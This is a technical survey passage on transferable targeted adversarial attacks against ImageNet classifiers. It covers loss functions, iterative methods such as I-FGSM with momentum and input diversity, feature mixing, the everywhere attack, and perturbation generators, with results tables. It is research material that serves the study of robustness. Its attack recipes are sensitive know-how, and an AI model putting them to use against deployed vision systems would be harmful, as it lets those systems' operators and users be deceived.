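# Transferable targeted attacks on image classifiers, and perturbation generators conditioned on text

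## The problem, the models involved and how success is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, though a person would see little or no difference. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the report on a contest that Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write that most machine-learning classifiers are vulnerable to such changes. They consider this a problem for AI safety because an attacker might one day use something similar to take control of much more powerful systems.

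An image altered to mislead one classifier will often also mislead another with a different architecture and different weights. This property, called transferability, allows attacks on classifiers whose internals the attacker has never seen.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose in advance. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so for each image 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and one for a targeted attack.

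Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends images to the model and uses the outputs it returns. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide these into score-based attacks, which use the numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. A transfer attack uses no queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on their own model, the surrogate, and then presents the perturbed image to the unseen victim model. A transferable targeted attack must make the victim predict a chosen class under this condition, the most restrictive of the three.

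### The formal problem

Write $x$ for the clean image, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $t$ for the target class and $F$ for the victim. The attacker wants a $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_i F(x+\delta)_i = t \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The first condition requires class $t$ to receive the victim's highest score. The second limits the change to any pixel value to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The attacker can neither evaluate nor differentiate $F$. They have only the surrogate $f$, so they solve the problem for $f$ and hope that the solution also works for $F$.

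Solving it for $f$ takes a quantity that gradients can push down. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, and cross-entropy measures how far those probabilities are from certainty on the target:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Suppose there are three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, and the attacker wants the third. Its probability is about 0.016, and the cross-entropy loss $L$ is 4.14. If a perturbation changes the logits to 4, 3 and 6, the probability rises to about 0.84, the loss falls to 0.17, and the classifier picks the third class. Attackers find such a perturbation by computing the gradient of $L$ with respect to the pixels. An iterative attack repeats this computation for each image separately. A generator is a network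 that, once trained, outputs a perturbation for any image in a single forward pass.

### The perturbation budget

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Most papers set $\epsilon$ to 16/255, with pixel values rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Each number in the file can therefore move up or down by at most 16, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The max-norm depends only on the largest single change, so an attacker can use the full 16 steps on all 268,203 numbers in a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

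The organisers of the 2017 contest drew the budget, epsilon, at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 images. Success rates depend a good deal on epsilon and are hard to interpret without it. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested the generator from *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* on the classifier VGG-16, and it hit the target class for 21% of images at 8/255, 46% at 12/255 and 63% at 16/255.

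### The usual test

Fang and colleagues use a test that follows earlier work on generators. The attacker trains the generator on the ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million photographs, with either Inception-v3 or ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The attack is then tested on seven convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, with no defence against attacks: the two surrogates plus Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, DenseNet-121, GoogleNet and VGG-16. Attacking the network used as the surrogate gives the white-box result, and the other six networks are the black-box victims.

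The test images come from the 2017 contest. Kurakin and colleagues collected images that were not in any public dataset, so that contestants could not have tuned their methods to them. They labelled the images with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave contestants 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring. The set of 1,000 has since become the field's usual test set, though *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating attacks with human judges, rejects it partly because some of the images have watermarks or look edited.

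In the eight-class protocol, the attacker targets each of eight fixed ImageNet classes with each of the 1,000 images, giving 8,000 trials per victim model. The classes are sea lion, barbell, swing, pickelhaube (a spiked helmet), fig, combination lock, hand-held computer and rock python. The targeted success rate is the percentage of trials in which the victim outputs the target class. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues report a rate of 53.39% on Inception-v3, or about 4,270 of the 8,000 trials.

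Success rates vary widely across victims and target classes. That same generator averages 58.4% over the six victims, but its rate ranges from 34% on Inception-ResNet-v2 to 86% on DenseNet-121. By target class, it ranges from 46% for the barbell to 76% for the rock python. The average also covers only eight of ImageNet's thousand classes. As an estimate for ImageNet classes in general, it has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, according to a rough calculation from the spread among the eight. Comparing two methods on the same eight classes is more reliable, because an easy class is likely to help both.

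Most work on iterative attacks follows a different protocol, derived from the contest's scoring rule. Each image has its own target label, so there are 1,000 trials per victim model, spread over many classes. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) and the benchmark of Wang and colleagues both use the 1,000 images, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a "random-target" variant. The protocol suits attacks that optimise each image separately, since they can use any target without extra computation. It suits single-target generators poorly, because researchers would have to train a separate network for each target class.

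Results from the two protocols are not directly comparable. The iterative attack Logit reaches 9.2% on VGG-16 in Fang and colleagues' eight-class results and 22.8% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The surrogates also differ (ResNet-152 in the first, ResNet-50 in the second), so the protocol may not explain the whole gap.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" as the percentage of images successful on the surrogate that also succeed on the victim. Other papers use the term for the percentage of all images that succeed on the victim. If 800 of 1,000 perturbed images succeed on the surrogate, and 400 of those but none of the other 200 succeed on the victim, the fooling rate is 50% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

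### CLIP

Several of the newer generators use CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that links pictures to text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length, called its text embedding. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

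Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. In each training step CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives an $N \times N$ table with the true pairs on the diagonal. A learned factor, the temperature, scales these similarities into logits $s_{ij}$ for image $i$ and text $j$. The loss is then cross-entropy taken in both directions:

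$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

In the first term, the texts are the classes, and the model must pick the right text for each image. In the second, it must pick the right image for each text. Radford and colleagues call this kind of objective contrastive. Their batches contain 32,768 pairs, so each step compares 32,768 correct pairings with more than a billion incorrect ones.

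CLIP can classify images into categories it was not explicitly trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each class, commonly with the template "a photo of a {class}", and CLIP embeds the phrases and the image. The predicted class is the one whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. The embedding of "a photo of a sea lion", for example, replaces the weight vector that an ordinary classifier learns for the class "sea lion". On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million training photographs.

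A multi-target generator serves many classes, so it needs an extra input, called the condition, that specifies the target class. The condition can be a class number or a text embedding, which also reflects how the class relates to pictures and to other phrases. Fang and colleagues use a text embedding of 512 numbers, produced by CLIP's text encoder. CLIP only supplies the condition and is neither the surrogate nor the victim in their attack. The training signal still comes from an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

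### Why the chosen class is the hard part

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the first large study of targeted transfer, found almost none. It established the problem, though later iterative attacks and generators have raised the rates a great deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly. For the targeted attacks, they picked a target label for each photograph by hand, far in meaning from the true label. They then optimised perturbations against one network at a time and tested them on the other four.

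| Surrogate | Untargeted: images the other four networks misclassified | Targeted: images the other four assigned to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81–89% | 1–2% |
| ResNet-101 | 79–88% | 1–3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77–82% | 1–4% |
| VGG-16 | 78–95% | 1–2% |
| GoogLeNet | 61–81% | 0–1% |

The targeted attack succeeded every time on the surrogate itself, so the optimisation was working. The distortion budget was not too tight either. Liu and colleagues' images had a root-mean-square change of about 23 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, whereas today's usual cap of 16 keeps that average at or below 16. The target labels still failed to transfer to other models, and distorting the images further did not help.

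Part of the explanation is geometric. Liu and colleagues took one photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that five networks gave it as they shifted the image along VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The border of the region with the correct label was in roughly the same place for all five networks. Farther out, the labels differed between networks, and no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane. An untargeted attack only has to cross that roughly shared border, but a targeted attack has to reach the region for one particular label, which may be somewhere else in the victim network or missing from that plane. This example covers only one photograph and one plane, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it, though it fits the table well.

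Attacking several surrogates at once helped. When Liu and colleagues optimised each image against four of the networks together, the fifth gave the target label for 46% of images if it was ResNet-50, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet, at a still larger distortion. They also tried the images on a commercial classification service, Clarifai. Of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone, 57% drew labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% drew labels close to the target. For the four-network images the figures were 76% and 18%. (The service has its own set of labels, so the researchers judged closeness by eye.)

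Targeted attacks also did worse than untargeted ones in the contest a year later. The best untargeted entry scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means success on every image against every defence, and the best targeted entry scored 0.40. A team from Tsinghua University submitted both. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it optimised them directly against several widely used networks, and presumably earned many of its targeted points from defences built on those networks.

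## Optimising a perturbation for one image at a time

An iterative attack starts from the clean image and makes the same kind of small correction many times over. At each step the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and keeps only the sign of each entry. They move every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Then they clip, which means pulling back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the valid range. Researchers call this the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM:

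$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{i+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_i - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x'_i, t))\big).$$

With the common settings $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 16$ on the 0–255 scale, the first step lowers a pixel value of 120 with a positive gradient to 118. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 104 after eight steps, and clipping keeps it there until the gradient changes sign. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, which suits a constraint that limits only the largest change.

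This procedure nearly always succeeds on the surrogate. But the surrogate's gradient depends on properties specific to that network as well as those it shares with others, and repeated steps fit the perturbation to both. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. Most attacks now combine three additions to I-FGSM that aim to reduce this overfitting.

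Momentum (MI) replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same total size:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x L(x'_i,t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x'_i,t)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{i+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_i - \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{i+1})\big).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight. A single unusual gradient can't reverse the update direction, and the attack is less likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum.

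At each step, with a probability of about 0.7, diverse inputs (DI) resizes the image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size before passing it to the surrogate. This favours patterns that work at many sizes and positions, because a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters helps at some steps and not others.

Translation invariance (TI) serves a similar purpose, which is to find a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Averaging the gradients of many shifted copies would be slow, so the attacker approximates that average by computing one gradient and blurring it with a small kernel, typically five pixels wide.

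Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested DI, MI and TI separately in targeted attacks. DI alone produced substantial transfer, while MI or TI alone barely improved it, and all three together worked best. They suggest that DI helps most because it draws new random settings at every step, whereas TI uses the same kernel throughout. MI steadies the direction of the updates but doesn't make it more accurate for a particular class.

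### Why cross-entropy stalls

Most early attacks minimised cross-entropy, which has a weakness when the goal is one particular class. Differentiating it with respect to the target's logit gives

$$L = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_t - 1 .$$

For any other class $j$, the derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, and these derivatives add up to $1 - p_t$. So as $p_t$ approaches 1, every component of the gradient shrinks towards zero. The alternative is to drop the softmax and maximise the target's logit directly, using the logit loss $L = -z_t$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_t$ is $-1$ whatever the value of $p_t$.

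| Probability of the target, $p_t$ | Lead of the target's logit over a single rival | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | −0.0001 | −1 |

The second column shows that, even with only two classes, a lead of about 9 in the logits already makes the gradient 5,000 times smaller than at the start. *Logit Margin Matters* tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead over its rivals grew quickly, then stayed at around 10 while all the logits fell together. Under the logit loss, the lead kept growing.

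There is a puzzle here, because I-FGSM throws away the size of the gradient. Multiplying every entry by 0.0001 leaves every sign unchanged, so shrinkage alone shouldn't stall the plain update. Momentum supplies part of the answer. Many implementations leave out the rescaling of each gradient, and then a step taken at $p_t = 0.5$ weighs as much in the running sum as 5,000 steps taken at 0.9999. The early steps fix the direction and the later ones can hardly alter it. Rescaling does not cure the problem completely, though. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, rescaled the gradients and still found that successive perturbations became nearly parallel in the last few steps, which they named "noise curing". (They measured this on only ten images.)

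The direction of the gradient also differs between the two losses. Let $\phi$ be the surrogate's final feature vector and $W_i$ the weights that turn it into the logit for class $i$. *Logit Margin Matters* derives

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial \phi} = -\sum_i p_i\,(W_t - W_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial \phi} = -W_t .$$

Cross-entropy pushes the features away from the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. Once the target is far ahead, the remaining probability tends to be concentrated in a few competing classes, so later steps separate the target from those classes on the surrogate. The competing classes may well be different on another network. The logit loss pushes towards the target class regardless of the other classes' probabilities.

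### More steps and a plainer loss

Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a loss whose gradient grows as the attack nears its goal. They measured distance in a Poincaré ball, a space in which distances stretch without limit towards the edge. The surrogate's logits $z$, divided by the sum of their absolute values, give one point $u$. The other point $v$ is a vector with 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, less a constant of 0.0001 that keeps it off the edge:

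$$L_{Po} = \text{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

Po+Trip combines the Poincaré loss with a triplet loss, which penalises the image unless its logits are closer in angle to the target label than to the true label by a set margin. The attack optimised each image for 20 steps against five networks at once and was tested on a sixth. The targeted success rate, averaged over the six choices of held-out network, was 29.1% with DI and cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré loss, and 38.0% with both losses.

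Twenty steps was normal at the time, because untargeted attacks converge in about that many. Zhao and colleagues argue that stopping so early had made simple attacks look weaker than they are. They ran cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss for up to 300 steps on the 1,000 contest images, each with its supplied target label, and used MI, DI and TI throughout. The rates below, in per cent, are for perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16.

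| Loss | DenseNet-121, 20 steps | DenseNet-121, 300 steps | VGG-16, 20 steps | VGG-16, 300 steps | Inception-v3, 20 steps | Inception-v3, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 42.6 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Po+Trip | 26.7 | 54.7 | 18.8 | 34.4 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Logit | 29.3 | 72.5 | 24.0 | 62.7 | 3.0 | 9.4 |

At 20 steps the three losses perform similarly on DenseNet-121, but by 300 steps the logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy. Stopping early can also reverse a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' ensemble test, Po+Trip led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. They attribute the reversal to overshooting, since Po+Trip deliberately enlarges the gradient. Because each signed step has a fixed length, though, larger gradients can affect the result only by outweighing earlier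 ones in the momentum sum, so the exact mechanism is not settled. The logit loss reached 88.1%, barely above cross-entropy, so this easy ensemble test did little to distinguish the two.

The success rate also depends on the target class. Zhao and colleagues ranked the thousand classes by the probability the classifier gave them on the clean image, then targeted a class of a given rank. For the second-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded more often than the logit loss, at 89.9% to 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, the logit loss succeeded more often, at 52.8% to 25.1%. *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the experiment. Its logit-loss figures agree to within two points at every rank, but its cross-entropy figures are much lower, at 77.4% for the second-ranked class and 7.0% for the last. The logit loss did better on hard targets in both experiments, but cross-entropy did better on the easiest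 target only in the first.

These simple attacks also compared well with methods that need much more training. The logit loss came within about six points of TTP, a generator trained separately for each class. The feature distribution attack trains a small auxiliary classifier for each target class at each layer it uses. Its creators had not released their code, so Zhao and colleagues could compare only with its published results for images that start as noise and can be changed without limit. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the feature distribution attack hit the target on VGG-16 for 48.1% of images, compared with 54.1% for cross-entropy and 74.2% for the logit loss. The unbounded images showed recognisable traces of the target class, which suggests that targeted transfer depends on features that different networks, and people, associate with that class.

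Carlini and Wagner's older loss also works on logits, but it pushes down rival classes as well as raising the target. It did consistently worse than the plain logit loss, perhaps because suppressing rivals interferes with raising the target. A later attack called SH avoids that conflict by suppressing other high-confidence labels using only the part of their gradient at right angles to the main direction of the attack. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues found that SH had an average success rate of 40.9% when transferring from ResNet-50, against 38.6% for the logit loss, so the conflict may partly explain why Carlini and Wagner's loss does worse.

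Even so, perturbations made on a poor surrogate still transfer badly. After 300 steps, the logit loss reached only 13.2% on DenseNet-121 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, and 5.3% with Inception-v3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer better from ResNet and DenseNet because these networks contain skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. They also tested images made on all four networks together against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. The returned labels included the target, or a label close to it in meaning, for 18 of 100 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy.

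### Calibrating the logits

If cross-entropy stalls because the softmax saturates, another remedy is to shrink the logits before applying the softmax. *Logit Margin Matters* tests three ways of doing so. One of them, temperature calibration, divides every logit by a constant $T$. With $T = 5$ and only one other class, the target logit must exceed the other logit by 46, rather than 9.2, before the target's probability reaches 0.9999.

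Margin calibration divides each logit $z_i$ by $\hat z_1 - \hat z_2$, the current gap between the two highest logits, so those two always differ by 1 after the division. Once the target class has the highest logit, its probability is at most $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the gradient with respect to the calibrated target logit has a magnitude of at least about 0.27.

Angle calibration drops cross-entropy and maximises the cosine between the image's features and the target's weights:

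$$L_{\text{angle}} = -\frac{W_t^{\top}\phi}{\|W_t\|\,\|\phi\|}.$$

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss had a success rate of 71.8% after 300 steps. Temperature calibration with $T = 5$ reached 77.8%, margin calibration 76.5% and angle calibration 77.2%. Combining temperature and angle calibration reached 82.4%. The combination helped even more from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, where it raised the rate from 43.5% to 61.9%. But with VGG-16 as the surrogate, angle calibration fell to 0.5% on DenseNet-121, compared with 13.9% for the logit loss. The researchers could not explain this drop.

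The temperature results also help explain why the logit loss works. At a very large $T$, the softmax gives all thousand classes nearly equal probability, so the pushes away from the other classes roughly cancel, leaving a gradient along $-W_t/T$. Taking the sign removes the factor $1/T$, so the attack should behave like the logit loss. At $T = 100$ it did, with 72.3% on DenseNet-121. The best result came at an intermediate temperature, where cross-entropy still pushes somewhat away from the other classes but spreads that push over many of them.

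The best temperature varied with the surrogate, which is awkward for an attacker with a new one. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, compute the divisor afresh for each image instead. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now standing for the mean and standard deviation of the logits, they divide by

$$C = \frac{\hat z_1 - \mu}{\sigma T}, \qquad T = 2 .$$

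If the top logit is 30 above the mean and the standard deviation is 3, then $C$ is 5, the same as a fixed temperature of 5. If the top logit rises further above the mean while the standard deviation stays the same, the divisor grows too. Weng and colleagues had first tried standardising the logits. The mean cancels inside the softmax, so this only divides the logits by $\sigma T$, which smoothed them too much as the attack went on.

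By itself, the normalised version adds little. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average success rate over sixteen victim models (including ResNet-50 itself) was 37.8%, compared with 37.3% for a fixed temperature of 5 and 34.8% for the logit loss. Its practical advantage is that the same setting can be used for every surrogate.

### Varying the picture and the features

DI belongs to a family of attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient. Wang and colleagues list others that average the gradients of rescaled copies or blend in a little of a picture from another category. Object-based diverse input (ODI) transforms the image more heavily by painting it onto the surface of a randomly chosen 3D object, such as a pillow, a book or a package, and rendering the object under varying conditions. This bends, tilts and relights the perturbation before it reaches the surrogate,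 so the attack has to find a pattern that still works after these changes.

Clean feature mixup (CFM) instead adds variation to the surrogate's intermediate features. The attacker stores these features for a batch of clean images and, at each step, randomly mixes some of them into the features of the perturbed images. The perturbation must then push the surrogate towards the target class despite features that point to other classes. Zeng and colleagues point out that CFM is not strictly a one-image method, since it uses features from other images.

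Weng and colleagues refine CFM by removing part of the clean features before mixing. They arrange a layer's features as a matrix $X$, with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength $s_k$. The strongest pattern contributes most to the surrogate's own prediction, so they subtract it:

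$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

They then mix $X'$ into the perturbed image's features in random proportions, channel by channel. They call this truncated feature mixing (TFM), and it is meant to make the attack depend less on how the surrogate recognises things. Removing only the strongest pattern worked better than removing the top two or half of the strongest.

Weng and colleagues tested these attacks on ten convolutional networks, using 300 steps, a budget of 16, and both MI and TI in every attack. The averages below, in per cent, are calculated from their results. Each covers nine victims and excludes the surrogate's own architecture, on which the attacks almost always succeed. RDI is a variant of DI that shrinks the padded image back to its original size, and the CFM and TFM rows build on it. The "slightly robust" ResNet-50 was trained to resist very small perturbations.

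| Attack | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Slightly robust ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 30.9 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| RDI | 44.0 | 61.8 | 4.9 |
| ODI | 66.0 | 68.2 | 21.7 |
| CFM | 72.0 | 77.0 | 32.9 |
| TFM | 72.9 | 79.1 | 34.7 |
| TFM with normalised calibration | 78.5 | 83.9 | 34.4 |

Mixing in clean features adds 28 points to RDI on the ordinary ResNet-50, and truncating those features adds about one more. Normalised calibration helps more here than it did alone, except with Inception-v3. When the attack is weak, changing the surrogate helps about as much as any of these refinements. With DI alone, replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with the slightly robust one nearly doubles the rate. The slightly robust model's advantage narrows to about five points for the strongest attacks.

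Self-universality (SU) is based on universal perturbations, single patterns that mislead a classifier when added to any image. Perturbations that work on many images also tend to transfer between models, but finding one normally requires many images. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses only one image and optimises the perturbation to work on different parts of it. At each step, the surrogate receives the whole perturbed image and a local crop. The attack pushes both towards the target class and increases the cosine similarity between their intermediate features. Because the crop contains little of the original object, the features the two inputs share should come mostly from the perturbation.

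The paper reports that adding SU to ODI gives an average gain of 6%. The gain over the plain logit loss was smaller. The researchers' explanation is that the logit term comes to dominate because it can grow without limit, while a cosine cannot exceed 1. Zeng and colleagues' tests gave similar results, with a rise from 38.6% to 42.2% for ResNet-50 and from 2.1% to 3.0% for Inception-v3.

### Newer attacks: competition and many small targets

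*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (2025) is a more direct successor to CFM's idea of making the perturbation compete. It builds a targeted and an untargeted perturbation together, and in every round it uses the untargeted gradient to hinder the targeted one, so that only a robust targeted pattern makes progress. A further term pulls the image towards the target class and away from the strongest other classes in the surrogate's feature space. The paper reports a 16.1% improvement over earlier competition-based attacks.

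The "everywhere" attack, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, is based on a different explanation of why attacks fail to transfer. They used attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's score for a class. In one of their examples, an attack computed on VGG-16 added evidence for "marmoset" to the lower part of a flower crown. ResNet-50's score for "marmoset" depended most on an area towards the lower right of the picture, and the attack failed on ResNet-50 and two other victim networks. The attacker cannot know which areas will matter most to an unseen network, so the everywhere attack adds evidence for the target class in as many places as it can.

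At each step the attack works as follows:

1. Apply DI to the current image and cut the result into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks.
2. Pick nine of the sixteen blocks at random. For each, make a new image that keeps only that block and fills the rest with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Feed these nine images and the whole image to the surrogate, all with the same target class.
4. Compute one gradient from the ten results, smooth it with TI, add it to the momentum, then update the perturbation and clip it.

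A block can succeed alone only if it contains enough evidence for the target, so the final perturbation repeats the target pattern across the picture. The method can be added to any iterative attack. The rates below are percentages averaged over four victim models, after 200 steps with random targets. Three are convolutional networks, and the fourth is Swin, a transformer, a newer type of network.

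| Surrogate | Logit | Logit + everywhere | CFM | CFM + everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 38.5 | 51.6 | 61.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 26.8 |

For every surrogate, CFM without the everywhere step still beats the logit loss with it. Combining CFM and the everywhere step helps further, so the two evidently do somewhat different things. The comparison matches the number of steps but not the computation, since the everywhere version processes ten images per step and the logit attack processes one.

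Zeng and colleagues checked their diagnosis directly. For 200 images attacked with cross-entropy on VGG-16, they measured how much of the victim's attention region the surrogate's region covered. With the everywhere step, coverage rose from 38% to 65% for ResNet-50 and from 25% to 50% for Inception-v3. Success in the main test rose too, but only from 0.3% to 16.4% on ResNet-50 and from zero to 1.8% on Inception-v3. Putting the target pattern in the right place evidently isn't enough if the victim doesn't classify it as the target. Cutting the image into isolated blocks is a severe form of random cropping, so part of the gain may have the same cause as DI's. The everywhere step also helped with the hardest targets, raising the logit attack's success rate from 25.8% to 36.1% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the least likely class as the target.

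## Generators trained for a single target class

An iterative attack starts from scratch on every image, whereas a generator is trained beforehand on many photographs to perturb an image so that the surrogate assigns it to the target class. Each generator in this section is trained for one target class. Gu and colleagues call these generators unconditional because the target is fixed in the weights and the only input is the image. A generator trained for "sea lion" can't be used to target "barbell", so the eight-class protocol requires eight generators.

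### The training loop

The generator is an encoder-decoder network. The encoder turns the photograph into a coarser grid of features, and the decoder turns those features back into an array the size of the photograph. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs, which can show anything.
2. Run them through the generator and bound its output, so that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$.
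3. Feed the perturbed photographs to the surrogate and compute a loss that measures how far its outputs are from the target.
4. Send the gradient of that loss back through the surrogate to the generator, and change only the generator's weights.

With $w$ for the generator's weights and $G_w(x)$ for the bounded perturbation, the attacker solves

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(f(x+G_w(x)),\,t\big)\big].$$

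The surrogate usually stays frozen during training and only supplies the gradient. An iterative attack computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas generator training backpropagates it further, to the generator's weights. The attacker no longer needs the surrogate once training ends.

There are two common ways to bound the output. Fang and colleagues pass the decoder's raw output $o$ through the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiply by the budget:

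$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(o).$$

With a budget of 16, a raw output of 0.5 changes the pixel value by 7.4, an output of 1 by 12.2, and an output of 3 by 15.9. The change never exceeds 16, whatever the decoder produces.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, clip instead. Their generator outputs a complete new image, which may look nothing like the original. They blur it slightly with a 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel $\mathcal{W}$, then pull every value back to within $\epsilon$ of the clean image:

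$$x' = \text{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(\mathcal{W} * G_w(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big).$$

The outer clip keeps the result within the valid pixel range. Blurring discourages the generator from relying on fine, high-frequency noise.

During training, clipping passes no gradient for values beyond the limit, while the hyperbolic tangent always passes some, though very little when the raw output is large.

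### Why training on many images may help

Fang and colleagues attribute the better transfer of generators, compared with attacks on single images, to the fact that a generator has to use the same weights for every photograph. An iterative attack can fit every pixel value to one image and one surrogate. When a generator is trained, a pattern that works only because of how the surrogate responds to the grass in one picture lowers the loss for that picture but does little for the others, so it has little influence on the weights. Patterns that signal the target class against any background have more influence because they lower the loss for many pictures.

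A single perturbation can push many different images toward a target class, and finding one doesn't require a generator. Zhao and colleagues computed such perturbations without any photographs, by running the logit attack for 300 steps on a plain grey image, and added them unchanged to all 1,000 contest images. When computed for and tested on the same network, they hit the target for 65.9% of images on VGG-16 and 22.8% on ResNet-50, averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes as targets.

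This argument is incomplete, because averaging over photographs removes what is peculiar to one photograph but not a quirk that the surrogate shows on every photograph. Training on several surrogates deals with such quirks more directly. When Naseer and colleagues trained their generator on VGG-19 alone, ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 45.9% of the perturbed images. With four VGG networks of different depths, the rate rose to 71.7%, even though all four came from the same family.

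### Losses based on the surrogate's labels: GAP and CD-AP

Poursaeed and colleagues introduced GAP (generative adversarial perturbations) in 2018. It uses the loop above with ordinary cross-entropy, so the generator's loss depends only on the probability the surrogate gives the target class, and falls as that probability rises.

Cross-entropy's fading gradient probably matters less when training a generator than in an iterative attack. Images in a batch that are already classified as the target contribute little, so the update comes mostly from the others and training continues.

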